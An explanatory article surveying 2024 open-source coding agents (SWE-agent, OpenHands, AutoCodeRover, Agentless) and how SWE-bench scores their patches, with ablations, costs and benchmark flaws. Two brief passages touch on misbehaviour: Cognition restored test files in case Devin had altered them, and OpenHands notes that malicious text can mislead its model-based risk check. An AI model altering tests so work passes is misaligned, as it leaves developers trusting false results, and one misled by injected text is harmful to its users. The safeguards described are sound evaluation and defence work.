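# Open-source coding agent scaffolds in 2024: SWE-agent, OpenHands, Agentless and AutoCodeRover

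## What were these systems built to do, and how was success measured?

Open-source coding agent scaffolds are programs that let a language model fix bugs in large, existing software projects. Research groups released several in 2024, including SWE-agent, OpenHands (originally named OpenDevin), AutoCodeRover and Agentless. Each of these four systems takes a written bug report and a copy of the project's code, and produces a patch, a proposed change to the code. Their developers compared them mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks patches by running tests.

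The base model is the trained language model without any software around it. It takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a file or run a test. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that supplies prompts, tools, a memory of earlier steps and a procedure. In some scaffolds, called agents, the base model chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one. In others, called pipelines, the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only does the work within each step.

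### One bug, from report to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the record of a run on a real bug in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. Every web request carries a method name such as GET. A user reported that when another program passed this name as raw bytes, which Python displays as b'GET', a line in sessions.py made the "b" and the quotation marks part of the name, and the request failed with a "404 Not Found" error. The user was not sure whether Requests or the other program was at fault.

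The base model, GPT-4 Turbo, began by searching for sessions.py. The scaffold returned two matches, and the model opened the one that did not look like a leftover build copy. The file had 671 lines, and the scaffold showed the first 100. The faulty line was not among them, so the model searched the file for the function named in the report and jumped to line 428. It added code to decode the method name if it was in bytes. Then it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a bytes method name. The request succeeded, and the model deleted the script and submitted the patch. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, which the model had not been shown.

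The search for line 428 is an example of localization, which means finding the files, functions and lines that must change. The run as a whole is an agent's work because each action depended on what the previous one found. Agentless is a pipeline and would process the same report in a fixed sequence, narrowing down the location, writing many candidate patches, and using tests to pick one. AutoCodeRover is between the two, with fixed search and patching stages but a model that chooses its own searches. These terms were not settled in 2024. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that "agent-based" has no fixed definition and counts AutoCodeRover among the agents.

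### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the public records of GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and discarded cases where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 issues, of which 850 come from the web framework Django and only 11 from the smaller framework Flask.

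A system under test receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the codebase averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The median human fix changes around 15 lines in a single function.

To score a patch, the evaluator restores the old version of the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs everything. Two groups of tests count:

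- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

The issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The median issue has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch scores zero if it fixes the reported bug but breaks one existing test, or if it cannot be applied to the code even after an automatic attempt to fix its formatting. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

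This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but it measures behaviour under particular tests, not the quality of the code. In the Requests example, the human developer called an existing helper function in the library, whereas the model wrote its own version of the same logic. Yang and colleagues note that such habits could make code harder to maintain. In *AutoCodeRover*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reviewed their system's passing solutions and judged two-thirds of them acceptable.

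### Three sets of issues, three different scales

Running a system on all 2,294 issues is slow and expensive, and some of the issues turned out to be defective, so two smaller sets appeared in 2024. The last column of the table gives the resolve rate of SWE-agent with GPT-4 on each set.

| Set | Issues | Release | Selection | SWE-agent with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | October 2023 | Automatic filtering only | 12.47% |
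| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | March 2024 | Self-contained bug fixes, mostly small | 18.00% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | August 2024 | Screening by human developers | 22.40% |

According to the SWE-bench page on Lite, the 300 issues in Lite are a sample of those left after filtering. The filters removed issues whose human fix touched more than one file or had more than three separate edits. They also removed issues with images or outside links, issues described in fewer than 40 words, and issues whose tests check the wording of error messages.

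Scores on the three sets are not comparable. SWE-agent's scores differ between rows of the table only because the issues differ. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a wider gap for GPT-4o in the Agentless scaffold, which resolves 33.2% of Verified but 16% of the full set. Papers from the first half of 2024 often give a Lite score, and many later announcements give a Verified score, so a chart that combines the two overstates progress.

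Lite and Verified are easier than the full set for different reasons. OpenAI grouped issues by how long an experienced developer would need to fix them and compared resolve rates within each group. The rates within each group were about the same on Lite as on the full set, so Lite is easier because a larger share of its issues are easy. On Verified, the rates within the groups were higher too, as expected if the screening had removed issues that no system could fairly solve. Verified still leans towards quick fixes, and fewer than 10% of its issues would take a developer more than an hour.

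### The starting point: retrieval and a single attempt

The first systems measured on SWE-bench were very short pipelines. A standard search method called BM25 ranked the project's files by the words they shared with the issue text. The scaffold filled the prompt with as many of the top files as would fit, and the base model wrote a patch in one attempt, without being able to look at another file or run anything. In the original experiments of 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set this way. Claude 3 Opus later reached 3.79%, which Yang and colleagues rounded to 3.8% and took as the previous best.

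Localization, or finding the code to change, was part of the problem. With a prompt limit of 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the issues. Raising the limit brought in more of the right files, but results got worse. Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% at 13,000 tokens to 1.22% at 50,000. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at picking out the relevant code from a long prompt.

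Better search alone would not have helped much, though. Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of issues even when it was given exactly the files that the human developer had edited. Many patches could not even be applied to the code, including more than half of those from Claude 3 Opus in the retrieval setting, and a model with one attempt cannot detect this and try again.

### Devin and the open alternatives

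In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a commercial agent for software development. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (15 March 2024) reports that Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, or 13.86%. The 570 were a random quarter of the full set. Devin worked in a copy of the repository for up to 45 minutes per issue, and could run code and revise its work. Cognition deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix, and restored the test files before scoring in case Devin had altered them.

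The company compared this result with 1.96% for retrieval and 4.80% for a model given the right files, but acknowledged that neither figure is strictly comparable with that of an agent free to explore the whole repository. With a sample of 570, the sampling error is also roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. The improvement over retrieval is far too large to be due to chance, but a lead of one or two points over a later system would be weak evidence that this agent was better.

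Outsiders could not tell what produced the jump. Cognition did not name Devin's base models, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a closed-source product whose details are unavailable. Access was by waiting list, as The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI* reported. Open projects followed within weeks:

- **12 March 2024, OpenDevin.** Neubig (2025), in *One Year of OpenHands*, gives this as the project's first day and Devin as its inspiration. Robert Brennan, an early contributor, told Hevesi (2024) that the repository at first held one paragraph of text promising to build Devin "but open source". The project later took the name OpenHands, and its paper, *OpenHands* (2024), came out in July.
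- **Around 2 April 2024, SWE-agent.** The Princeton group that had led the work on SWE-bench released the code first and the paper in May.
- **April 2024, AutoCodeRover.** A team at the National University of Singapore reported 19% on Lite.
- **July 2024, Agentless.** A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released a pipeline as a challenge to the agents. An updated version later in the year reached 32.00% on Lite.

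The exact date of SWE-agent's release is uncertain, but its code was public about a month or more before the paper appeared in May. An early copy of the README, the introductory page of its code repository, gives a score of 12.29% and lists the paper as due in April. A blog post by the company noze, *SWE-agent*, dates the release to 2 April, while the news list on the SWE-bench website puts it in March. The website entry is weak evidence for March because it gives the May paper's score, 12.47%, so its wording was probably written later. On either date, SWE-agent was close to Devin's score within weeks of the Devin announcement.

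### Flaws that researchers found in 2024

Cognition had already noticed one defect in the benchmark. The hidden test for one Django issue passes only if the patch produces an error message with an exact wording, which even a skilled system could not work out because the issue text does not give it.

Xia and colleagues manually checked all 300 Lite issues for such problems. In 4.3% of them, the issue text contained the exact patch, which a system could copy. A further 9.7% described the complete solution in words. The text lacked information needed to pass the tests, such as the name of a new function, in 10.0% of the issues, and it proposed a different solution from the one the developers adopted in 5.0%. Some of these cases depended on the text of an error message, although Lite's selection rules were supposed to exclude such cases.

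The team removed issues whose descriptions gave the exact patch, proposed a misleading fix or lacked necessary information, and called the remaining 249 SWE-bench Lite-S. Scores changed little. Agentless rose from 32.00% to 33.73% and stayed in ninth place among the systems compared, while SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 18.00% to 16.87%. Leaked answers raise scores and impossible issues lower them, so the flaws partly cancel out, and they affected the scores themselves more than the ranking of systems.

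OpenAI carried out a larger check because it used SWE-bench to measure how well its models could work autonomously and suspected that the benchmark understated their ability. It had 93 developers with Python experience examine 1,699 issues drawn at random from the full set. Three developers independently rated each issue from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded any issue that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 on either measure.

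The annotators flagged 38.3% of the issues for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample for these and other defects. In one discarded issue, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers later chose in a discussion the system cannot see.

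The figure of 68.3% overstates how much of SWE-bench was unsolvable, because taking the harshest of three opinions on each issue was bound to remove sound issues along with bad ones. OpenAI says the filtering was probably overzealous. From the remaining issues, it kept as many of the hardest as it could and chose the rest at random to reach the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It also worked with the benchmark's creators on new evaluation software that runs each project in a standard container, since faulty installations had sometimes caused correct patches to fail.

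Human screening could not show whether a model had been trained on the answers. Jimenez and colleagues had found in 2023 that most models did about as well on issues from 2023 onwards as on older ones. Claude 2, given the right files, resolved 4.23% of the newer issues and 4.87% of the older ones. This is some evidence that the models of that time were not simply recalling answers. OpenAI still warned in August 2024 that the issues and their fixes were public, and that the internet text used to train large models was likely to include them.

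## How do SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose each step?

SWE-agent and OpenHands run the base model in a loop and add the result of each action to the prompt for the next, whereas the retrieval systems of 2023 gave the model a single attempt. The two projects differ mainly in the actions they offer. SWE-agent provides a small set of commands for reading and editing code, while OpenHands lets the model run whatever code it writes and use a web browser.

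### The loop in SWE-agent

A SWE-agent run starts with three messages from the scaffold. The first describes the setting, the available commands and the format for replies. The second is a demonstration, the record of a successful run on a different issue. The third contains the issue text and some tips, which Yang and colleagues wrote after reading failed runs. One tip is to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it, and another is that a command that failed once will fail again unless the model changes it.

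In each turn after that, the model writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, and exactly one command. The scaffold runs the command in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and returns the output, called an observation. If the command prints nothing, the scaffold reports that it ran successfully, because models otherwise wasted turns checking whether it had. If a reply is in the wrong format, the scaffold returns an error message and asks the model to try again. The run ends after three such replies in a row, when the model issues the "submit" command, or when model use has cost $4. If the run reaches the cost limit, the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

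### An interface for models instead of people

SWE-agent runs on top of the Linux shell, the standard text interface for entering commands, and the model can also use ordinary shell commands. Yang and colleagues found that these commands suit language models poorly. The usual command for displaying a file prints the whole file, and a text search can return many irrelevant lines. Changing several lines with the standard editing command takes several attempts, and the shell doesn't show whether each one worked.

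Human programmers avoid these problems with graphical editors such as VSCode, but the models of early 2024 could not operate graphical programs directly. People can also skim past text they do not need, whereas every line in a model's prompt costs money and may distract it. The researchers therefore treated models as a new kind of user and designed an agent-computer interface (ACI) for them. An ACI consists of the commands a model may use and the form in which it receives the results. SWE-agent's has four main parts:

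- Three search commands look for file names, or for text in a file or folder. They return at most 50 results. If there are more, the scaffold shows none of them and asks for a narrower search.
- The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line.
- The editor replaces a range of lines with new text and then displays the result. Before accepting a change to Python code, it runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors without executing it. If the change introduces a syntax error or an undefined name, the scaffold undoes it and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original.
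- The history keeps the last five observations in full and reduces each older one to a single line saying how much text the scaffold removed. The model's earlier thoughts and commands stay, so it retains its plan without outdated copies of files.

The syntax check can get in the way of edits that take several steps. For example, if the model deletes an argument from a function's first line while the code below still uses it, the linter reports an undefined name and the scaffold rejects the edit. The model has to remove the later uses first or change everything in one edit, which may be impossible if the function is longer than the viewer's window.

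Yang and colleagues summarised their approach in four design principles:

1. Actions should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
2. Actions should be compact, so that one command completes a whole operation such as a multi-line edit.
3. Feedback should be informative but concise.
4. Guardrails should stop errors from spreading and help the model recover from them.

They chose the design by reading runs on a separate development set and comparing settings on 37 of its issues. With the chosen settings, which included a viewer that showed 100 lines, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 15.1% of those issues on average. The model resolved 10.8% when the viewer showed 200 lines. Because they tuned the design on separate issues, the test scores do not simply reflect adjustment to the test.

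### How much the interface added

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full set and 18.00% of Lite. Claude 3 Opus reached 10.46% and 13.00% with the same interface, so the design was also useful to a model it wasn't developed for. The open models tested, including Llama 3, did poorly. Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few for a long run.

To separate the effect of the interface from that of the loop, Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite in a loop with only the plain Linux shell. They tested both scaffolds with and without the demonstration:

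| Scaffold | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 7.33% | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% | 18.00% |
| Difference | 9.0 points | 7.0 points |

The SWE-agent paper's introduction reports a 10.7 percentage point advantage over the shell, but this includes the benefit of a demonstration that only SWE-agent was given. The advantage is 7.0 points when both have a demonstration and 9.0 points when neither does. The paper also reports a 64% relative improvement, which is measured against the stronger shell result, the one with a demonstration.

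Retrieval with a single attempt resolved 2.67% of Lite with the same model. Moving from retrieval to a shell with a demonstration added 8.3 percentage points, and moving from the shell to SWE-agent added another 7.0, so the loop and the interface contributed about equally. The loop accounted for most of the extra cost, though, as the average resolved issue cost $0.13 with retrieval, $1.46 with the shell and $1.67 with SWE-agent.

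Chance variation between runs cannot explain a gap of 7 points, because SWE-agent's score stayed between 17.33% and 18.67% in six repeated runs on Lite. The issues it resolved changed a good deal between runs, however, and SWE-agent resolved 32.67% of all Lite issues at least once. A scaffold that could reliably recognise the correct patch among six attempts would have nearly doubled the score with the same base model.

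### Which parts mattered

The group then ran ablations, changing one part of the interface at a time. All of these results are for GPT-4 Turbo on Lite:

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
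| All old observations kept in full | 15.0% |

The editor made the largest difference. Without it, the model had to overwrite entire files or use the shell's editing commands, and it scored slightly lower than with the plain shell. The other tools apparently helped little when the model could not edit reliably.

The search experiment is the best evidence that software designed for people can be wrong for models. The one-at-a-time version imitates the search function in editors such as VSCode, where the user steps from one match to the next. A person stops after a few matches, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every one, and sometimes used up its budget or filled its context window before doing anything else. It did better with no special search commands than with this version.

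These figures describe one model from late 2023 and do not show that later models need the same help. By February 2026, the official SWE-bench leaderboard had a "Bash Only" category that compared base models in mini-SWE-agent, a successor to SWE-agent that goes back to the plain shell (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

### How runs succeeded and failed

More than half of the successful runs on the full set, 156 of 286, began with the model creating a file, writing a script to reproduce the bug and running it. From about the fifth turn, most runs alternated between editing code and executing it. SWE-agent also chose the right files more often than retrieval did. On a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary files, it scored 59% with GPT-4 Turbo, against 45% for retrieval with Claude 3 Opus. This comparison is imperfect because the models differed.

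Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. The model submitted 93% of its successful patches before reaching the spending limit. Yang and colleagues concluded that a larger budget would probably not help much, because when its first approach failed, the model tended to keep making small edits instead of trying something else.

The SWE-agent researchers used GPT-4o to sort 248 failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause. In 52.0% of them, the model had changed a relevant part of the code, but the fix was wrong or too specific to the example in the issue. Another 23.4% failed because the model got stuck in a series of rejected edits. These shares are approximate because the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on only 15 runs and agreed with 87% of them.

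Even with the improved editor, 51.7% of runs on the full set contained at least one rejected edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%, and it kept falling with further rejections. Part of this decline may be because difficult edits are more likely to fail. A better editor could have helped only with this kind of failure. The larger group of failures, in which the model found the right place but wrote the wrong fix, depended more on how well the base model understood the code.

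### OpenHands and actions written as code

OpenHands is a general platform, and bug fixing is one of its uses. By the time of the paper, it hosted more than ten agents from different contributors. All of them work through an event stream, a chronological record of actions, observations and user messages. To add an agent, a developer only has to write a function that reads this record and returns the next action. Because user messages enter the same record, the user can interrupt a run and correct the agent.

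In the 2024 design, OpenHands started a new container for each session as a sandbox, isolating the agent's actions from the rest of the user's computer. The sandbox contained a shell, a Python session and a Chromium web browser. The user chose which folder the agent could access. A small server in the sandbox executed each action and sent back the result.

The default agent in OpenHands, CodeActAgent, is named after CodeAct, an approach in which the model acts by writing code. It writes shell commands, Python or a simple language for controlling the browser, whereas many other agent frameworks have the model choose a tool from a list and fill in a structured form. The model can combine several operations in one action, such as a loop that makes the same change in twenty files. It can also write a new function when no suitable tool exists. If it needs information from the user, it can send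 a message instead of running code.

Even with general-purpose code, OpenHands agents still needed an interface like the one SWE-agent had introduced. OpenHands includes a library of ready-made Python functions called AgentSkills, and its functions for editing and scrolling through files are adapted from SWE-agent and Aider, another open-source coding tool. Other functions extract text from PDF files or describe images. The developers add a function only if the model could not easily write the code itself, or if the function calls another model. There is no function for reading spreadsheets, for example, because models can already do this with the usual Python library.

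An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent. CodeActAgent has limited browsing abilities, so it passes complicated web tasks to a specialised BrowsingAgent. *OpenHands* reports that this delegation barely reduced accuracy. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, BrowsingAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 15.5% of the tasks alone and 15.3% when CodeActAgent delegated to it.

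### Did generality come at a price?

CodeActAgent resolved 26.0% of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an average cost of $1.10, and 22.0% with GPT-4o. Three of the five specialised systems that *OpenHands* compares it with scored slightly higher than 26.0%, up to 27.3% for an early version of Agentless with GPT-4o. AutoCodeRover (19.0%) and SWE-agent (18.0%) scored lower, but both used older models.

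The OpenHands developers cited the agent's results on other kinds of tasks as evidence of its generality. With the same instructions, it scored 15.3% on WebArena and 52.0% on a difficult subset of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Earlier results were 14.4% on WebArena, from a web agent using GPT-4 Turbo, and 38.8% on GPQA, from GPT-4 with a few worked examples. Those earlier results came from older models, so the comparisons are weak evidence of whether OpenHands improved the model's performance. They do support the claim that one agent could handle coding, web tasks and science questions.

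A later independent test held the base model constant. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, ran seven agent frameworks with DeepSeek-V3.1. The results for SWE-agent and OpenHands were:

| Task | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, issues resolved | 159 of 300 (53%) | 146 of 300 (49%) |
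| Total cost on Lite | $42.16 | $54.48 |
| Vulnerabilities found in blockchain programs | 87 of 115 (76%) | 68 of 115 (59%) |
| New programs written from a description, quality score from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The difference of 13 issues on Lite could be due to chance, and SWE-agent may have had an advantage because the prompts for that task were adapted from its own with minor changes. OpenHands scored highest of all seven frameworks at writing new programs, but SWE-agent did clearly better at finding vulnerabilities, a task it was not designed for. Its specialised interface for editing code evidently did not prevent the model from doing other work with code.

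### OpenHands from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Robert Brennan, Xingyao Wang and Graham Neubig founded a company, All Hands AI, to develop OpenHands, which had begun as a volunteer project (Neubig, 2024, *Introducing All Hands AI*). On 1 November *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) reported 41.7% on SWE-bench Lite and 53% on SWE-bench Verified with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Lite score was almost 16 points higher than in the earlier paper, but both the agent and the model had changed, so the two scores alone cannot show which change was responsible.

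By April 2025 the score on Verified was 60.6%, according to Wang (2025) in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*. That work also used a critic, a second model that chooses among several attempts at the same issue. OpenHands also released its own base model, which was built on an open model from the Qwen family and could run on a single consumer graphics card. It resolved 37.2% of the issues in Verified.

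OpenHands had grown so quickly that it was difficult to maintain. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a complete redesign, called V1. In the old version, V0, the agent and its sandbox ran as separate processes, so a session could be corrupted if one crashed while the other kept running. V0's settings had also spread across more than 140 fields and 2,800 lines of code.

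OpenHands V1 keeps the event stream, but the model now requests actions through structured tool calls, which the software checks before running. When the history grows too long, V1 replaces older events with a summary in the prompt and keeps the full record on disk. SWE-agent's one-line placeholders served a similar purpose.

The sandbox also became optional in V1, which by default runs directly on the user's computer. This gives the agent easier access to local files and tools but removes a layer of protection. Developers can compensate by having a model rate the risk of each action and requiring the user's approval for dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious text can mislead this check and that its ratings are inconsistent.

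The company ran both versions for real users for 15 days. Failures caused by its own software fell from 78 to 30 per thousand conversations, largely because V1 no longer depended on a network connection between agent and sandbox. On Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 68.0% in both versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.6% in V0 and 72.8% in V1. The developers attribute this gain to V1's support for extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that feature, but it does show that an outdated scaffold can hold back a newer model, since Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4 in V0.

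The paper's later results include 76.6% on Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, when the best published score for any system was 79.2%. By then other researchers were using OpenHands as a standard setup for testing base models. *Devstral* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, used it for all its evaluations, with the browser switched off.

OpenHands took on this role with the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs different base models in the V1 software. It covers fixing issues, building new applications, web interface work, software testing and gathering information. In an update three months after the launch, Michelini and Neubig's *The OpenHands Index* ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first overall, with GPT-5.5 close behind. Many models did well at fixing issues in Python projects, the task on which the 2024 systems had competed, but the gaps between models were wider in large new projects and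 software testing.

In 2026 OpenHands also offered Agent Canvas, a control program that can run OpenHands' own agent or commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. The main OpenHands repository had about 85,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) by then, up from 32,000 when the 2024 paper was written.

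## How do AutoCodeRover and Agentless fix more of the procedure in advance?

AutoCodeRover and Agentless leave the base model fewer decisions than SWE-agent and OpenHands do. AutoCodeRover has two fixed stages, but the model chooses its own searches in the first. Agentless follows a fixed pipeline throughout.

AutoCodeRover was split into two stages to work around the weaknesses of early 2024 models. Ruan (2025) recalls in *Introducing Sonar Foundation Agent* that a single agent often lost track of code it had read early in a run and sometimes never wrote a patch. The team therefore had one agent collect the relevant code and a second agent write the patch.

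### Searching code by its structure

SWE-agent's search commands look for text in files. AutoCodeRover searches the project's abstract syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts: a file contains classes, and a class contains methods, the functions that belong to it. The model has seven search commands of three kinds:

- Class searches return only an outline of the class, including the names of its methods.
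- Method searches return the method's full code. The model can limit them to one class or file.
- Code searches find a given snippet and return it with three lines on either side.

Bug reports often mention classes or methods by name, and the model in AutoCodeRover starts from these hints. In each round it requests several searches at once, reads the results and judges whether it understands the issue well enough. If so, it names the places to change; otherwise it begins another round, up to a limit of ten. Zhang and colleagues chose to search in rounds because a single search can miss the cause of a bug, and running every possible search at once would overload the prompt.

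The patch-writing agent then receives the issue, the chosen locations and the record of the searches. It has up to three attempts to produce a correctly formatted patch that applies to the code and has no syntax errors. In the standard setup, it cannot run the patched program as the model in SWE-agent can, so it does not catch a patch that is well-formed but wrong.

### A worked example from Django

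The issue django-13933 is a feature request for ModelChoiceField, a form field in which users pick from a list of database records. The field's error message for an invalid choice did not include the rejected value.

1. The model searched for ModelChoiceField and the similar class ModelMultipleChoiceField. It also guessed that a method named "clean" might handle validation, and searched for that.
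2. The results showed that ModelChoiceField had no "clean" method of its own, but its outline listed two others, "to_python" and "validate". The code of ModelMultipleChoiceField showed how the similar class put the value into its message. The model requested the two newly found methods.
3. It chose "to_python" as the place to change, because this method raised the error and left out the value.
4. The patch-writing agent changed that line to insert the value into the message.

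The human developer passed the value to the error as a separate parameter, while the model directly inserted it into the text. The model's patch still passed the tests. The issue text mentioned neither "to_python" nor "validate", so the model could find them only by using the results of one search to choose the next.

### Scores with and without the developers' tests

With GPT-4 Turbo, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (19.0%) at an average cost of $0.43. SWE-agent resolved 54, a difference that could be due to chance. The issues they resolved overlapped only partly, with 26 unique to AutoCodeRover and 23 to SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoCodeRover missed those 23 mainly because the model called nonexistent search commands, such as one for finding a file, and did not always recover from the error message.

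AutoCodeRover resolved 26.0% of Lite issues in at least one of three runs, which together cost $1.30 per issue. Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* that AutoCodeRover was more effective than Devin. On the 570 issues that Cognition used to test Devin, this is true only if success in any of three runs counts (18.77% against Devin's 13.86%). In a single run, AutoCodeRover resolved 12.63%.

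The researchers also tried adding spectrum-based fault localization, an older debugging technique that compares the code run by failing tests with the code run by passing tests. One common formula, Ochiai, gives each method this score:

suspiciousness = f / √(F × n)

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the method, F is the total number of failing tests, and n is the number of tests, passing or failing, that run the method. Suppose there is one failing test. If that test and three passing tests run a method, the method scores 1/√4, or 0.5. If 99 passing tests run it instead of three, it scores 0.1.

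AutoCodeRover gave the model a list of the five most suspicious methods before its first search. This helped with django-13964, a report of data loss that used two classes, Product and Order, only to demonstrate the bug. The model searched for those two classes when it didn't have the list. Given the list, it instead looked up the third and fifth methods, which fitted the wording of the report better than the top one did. The human developer had fixed the bug in the third method.

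The resolve rate rose to 22.0%, but this experiment used the developers' tests, which do not exist when a user first reports a bug. AutoCodeRover also checked its patches against those tests and could try again if a patch failed. The gain of nine issues therefore cannot be attributed to fault localization alone, and the score is not comparable with those of systems that did not use the tests.

### How many passing patches were correct

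Zhang and colleagues manually compared the passing patches with the developers' fixes. Of the 78 issues resolved in at least one of the three runs, 51 (65%) had a patch that behaved the same as the developers' fix. Those 51 issues make up 17% of Lite.

Nearly all the other passing patches changed the right methods incorrectly. Some followed a preliminary fix suggested in the issue, which the developers had not adopted. Others handled only the case the user mentioned, whereas the developers had also fixed similar cases. Such patches could still help a developer find the code that needed changing.

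The team then built a successor, *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), to deal with unreliable patches. It keeps the structural search and makes three main additions: the model writes a test that reproduces the bug, describes how each function it reads should behave, and acts as a reviewer that examines the patch and the test together. In one scikit-learn issue, the program crashed because it tried to convert text to numbers in two places, and the first patch fixed only one. The reviewer ran the test, got the same error and explained what was missing. The next patch fixed both.

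SpecRover resolved 31.0% of Lite at $0.65 per issue. It mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model than AutoCodeRover's GPT-4 Turbo, so the 12-percentage-point improvement does not measure the effect of the new scaffold alone. A manual check found 56 of its 93 passing patches equivalent to the human fix, about the same proportion as for AutoCodeRover. The reviewer was modestly effective at filtering patches. Among 119 issues with a generated test, it accepted 52 patches, half of them correct, and rejected 16 correct ones.

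### The case against agents

Xia and colleagues went further and asked whether the model needed to make decisions about the procedure at all. They had three objections to the agents of 2024:

- Tools are a source of errors. The model has to call each one in an exact format, and a badly designed or misused tool wastes turns and money.
- Agents make many decisions with few checks. A run can last 30 or 40 turns, which gives the model many chances to go astray and makes it hard for developers to find the turn where it did.
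- Models are poor at correcting themselves. If an agent writes a faulty script to reproduce a bug, for example, the misleading result can affect everything it does afterwards.

More than half of SWE-agent's runs contained a rejected edit, which supports the concern about tools. But all three objections depend on how capable the model is, so they apply less to models that use tools well and notice their mistakes.

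### The Agentless pipeline

The October 2024 version of Agentless works as follows:

1. **Files.** The model reads the issue and a list of the project's folders and files, and names the suspicious ones. A separate search ranks files by how close their content is in meaning to the issue. Agentless combines the two results and keeps three files.
2. **Classes and functions.** The model sees a skeleton of each file, with the headings of classes and functions but not the code inside them. It lists the ones that seem relevant.
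3. **Lines.** The model reads the full code of those parts and chooses where to edit. Agentless repeats this step to get four sets of locations.
4. **Patches.** For each set, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 in total. Each patch quotes the old code and gives its replacement, so the model does not have to rewrite whole files.
5. **Reproduction test.** The model writes 40 versions of a test that should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Agentless discards those that do not reproduce the bug and keeps the most common of the rest.
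6. **Selection.** Agentless runs the project's existing tests, leaving out any that the model expects a proper fix to break. It keeps the patches with the fewest failures, and among these the ones that pass the reproduction test. If none pass, it ignores that test. The remaining patches go to a majority vote, in which the most frequent patch wins after Agentless has removed differences in spacing and comments.

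The narrowing saved money and improved accuracy. In the second step, the model found the right classes and functions in 58.3% of issues when given skeletons, at a cost of $0.02, and in 53.7% when given complete files, at $0.15. Xia and colleagues suggest that long prompts reduced the model's accuracy, as they had in the retrieval experiments of 2023.

Keeping the four sets of locations separate also helped. Agentless resolved 96 issues this way, but only 85 when it merged the sets into one longer prompt, even though the merged set was more likely to contain the right lines.

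### Choosing among 40 patches

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite issues (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70. Xia and colleagues measured how much each part of the selection contributed:

| How Agentless chooses the patch | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 77 (25.7%) |
| Existing tests, then vote | 81 (27.0%) |
| Existing and reproduction tests, then vote | 96 (32.0%) |
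| Perfect choice among all candidates | 126 (42.0%) |

Existing tests raised the number of solved issues by only four. The old code already passed these tests, so they can show that a patch has broken something but not that it has fixed the bug. Reproduction tests added 15, despite being unreliable. For 213 issues, Agentless produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of these tests reported the bug as fixed when the researchers applied the developers' own patch. Agentless ignores a test that no candidate patch passes, which limits the damage from bad tests.

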